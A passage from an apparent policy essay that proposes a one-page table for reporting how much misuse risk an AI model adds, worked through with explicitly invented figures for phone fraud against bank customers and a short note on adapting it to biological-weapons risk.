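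The shared ranges could still be wrong, and an error would affect every company's report. Errors would be easier to find if the body that set the ranges published its evidence where possible and let developers add their own values alongside the official ones. Until a public body exists, companies could agree on common ranges themselves, but outsiders would have good reason to suspect them of choosing low ones.

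### A one-page reporting table

The example below uses invented values for a hypothetical Model C. It concerns criminals who call people and pretend to be from their bank. The entries at the top define what the estimate covers.

| Entry | Model C |
|---|---|
| Date and expiry | 1 March 2027; expires 1 September 2027, or when voice features change |
| Products covered | Chat, voice and the programming interface |
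| Attackers | Organised fraud groups; one group counts as one actor |
| Attempt | One person telephoned |
| Area and period | One country, one year |
| Other companies' models | Available in every column below |
| Prediction to check | The developer finds 50 to 140 fraud groups in the first year |
| Given only to auditors | Detection rates for each type of campaign |

The second part contains the estimate. "Without Model C" is the baseline, and the other two columns show what the safeguards do.

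| | Without Model C | Model C, no safeguards | Model C with safeguards | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud groups (N) | 400 | 500 | 440 | Police estimate; survey of experts |
| Calls per group (a) | 5,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | Telephone records; cost study |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.22% | Trial with volunteers |
| Loss per success (h) | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | Bank records |
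| Expected yearly loss (H) | $16.0 million | $40.0 million | $23.2 million | N × a × p × h |
| Added by Model C | – | $24.0 million | $7.2 million | Difference from the baseline |
| 90% range for the added loss | – | $6 million to $90 million | $1 million to $30 million | Repeated random draws from a range for each factor |

With these values, the safeguards prevent $16.8 million of the $24 million in added losses, or 70%. If every column had 1.5 times as many groups as the police counted, the added loss with safeguards would rise to $10.8 million, but the safeguards would still prevent 70%. Comparing safeguards therefore doesn't require an accurate count of criminals, as long as the count is off by the same factor in every column.

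The added loss itself is more sensitive to the baseline. If groups without Model C would have made 6,000 calls each instead of 5,000, the baseline loss would be $19.2 million, and the loss added with safeguards would fall from $7.2 million to $4.0 million. A report should include at least one calculation like this for the assumption that affects the result most. Here, the developer could see from it that collecting better data on how many calls fraud groups already make would be a good use of its research budget.

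A version for biological weapons would need to give the yearly chance of an attack instead of a dollar total, because an average of 0.002 attacks a year is easy to misread as zero. It would also report novices and trained biologists separately, since they differ so much in ability and intent. The developer would probably give the rows for individual factors only to a government agency and publish the added risk as a range. For the "prediction to check" entry, the developer could predict something that happens more often than attacks, such as how many accounts its reviewers will find repeatedly trying to get past the biological safeguards. The number of attacks would not work, because it would almost certainly be zero whether the estimate was right or wrong.
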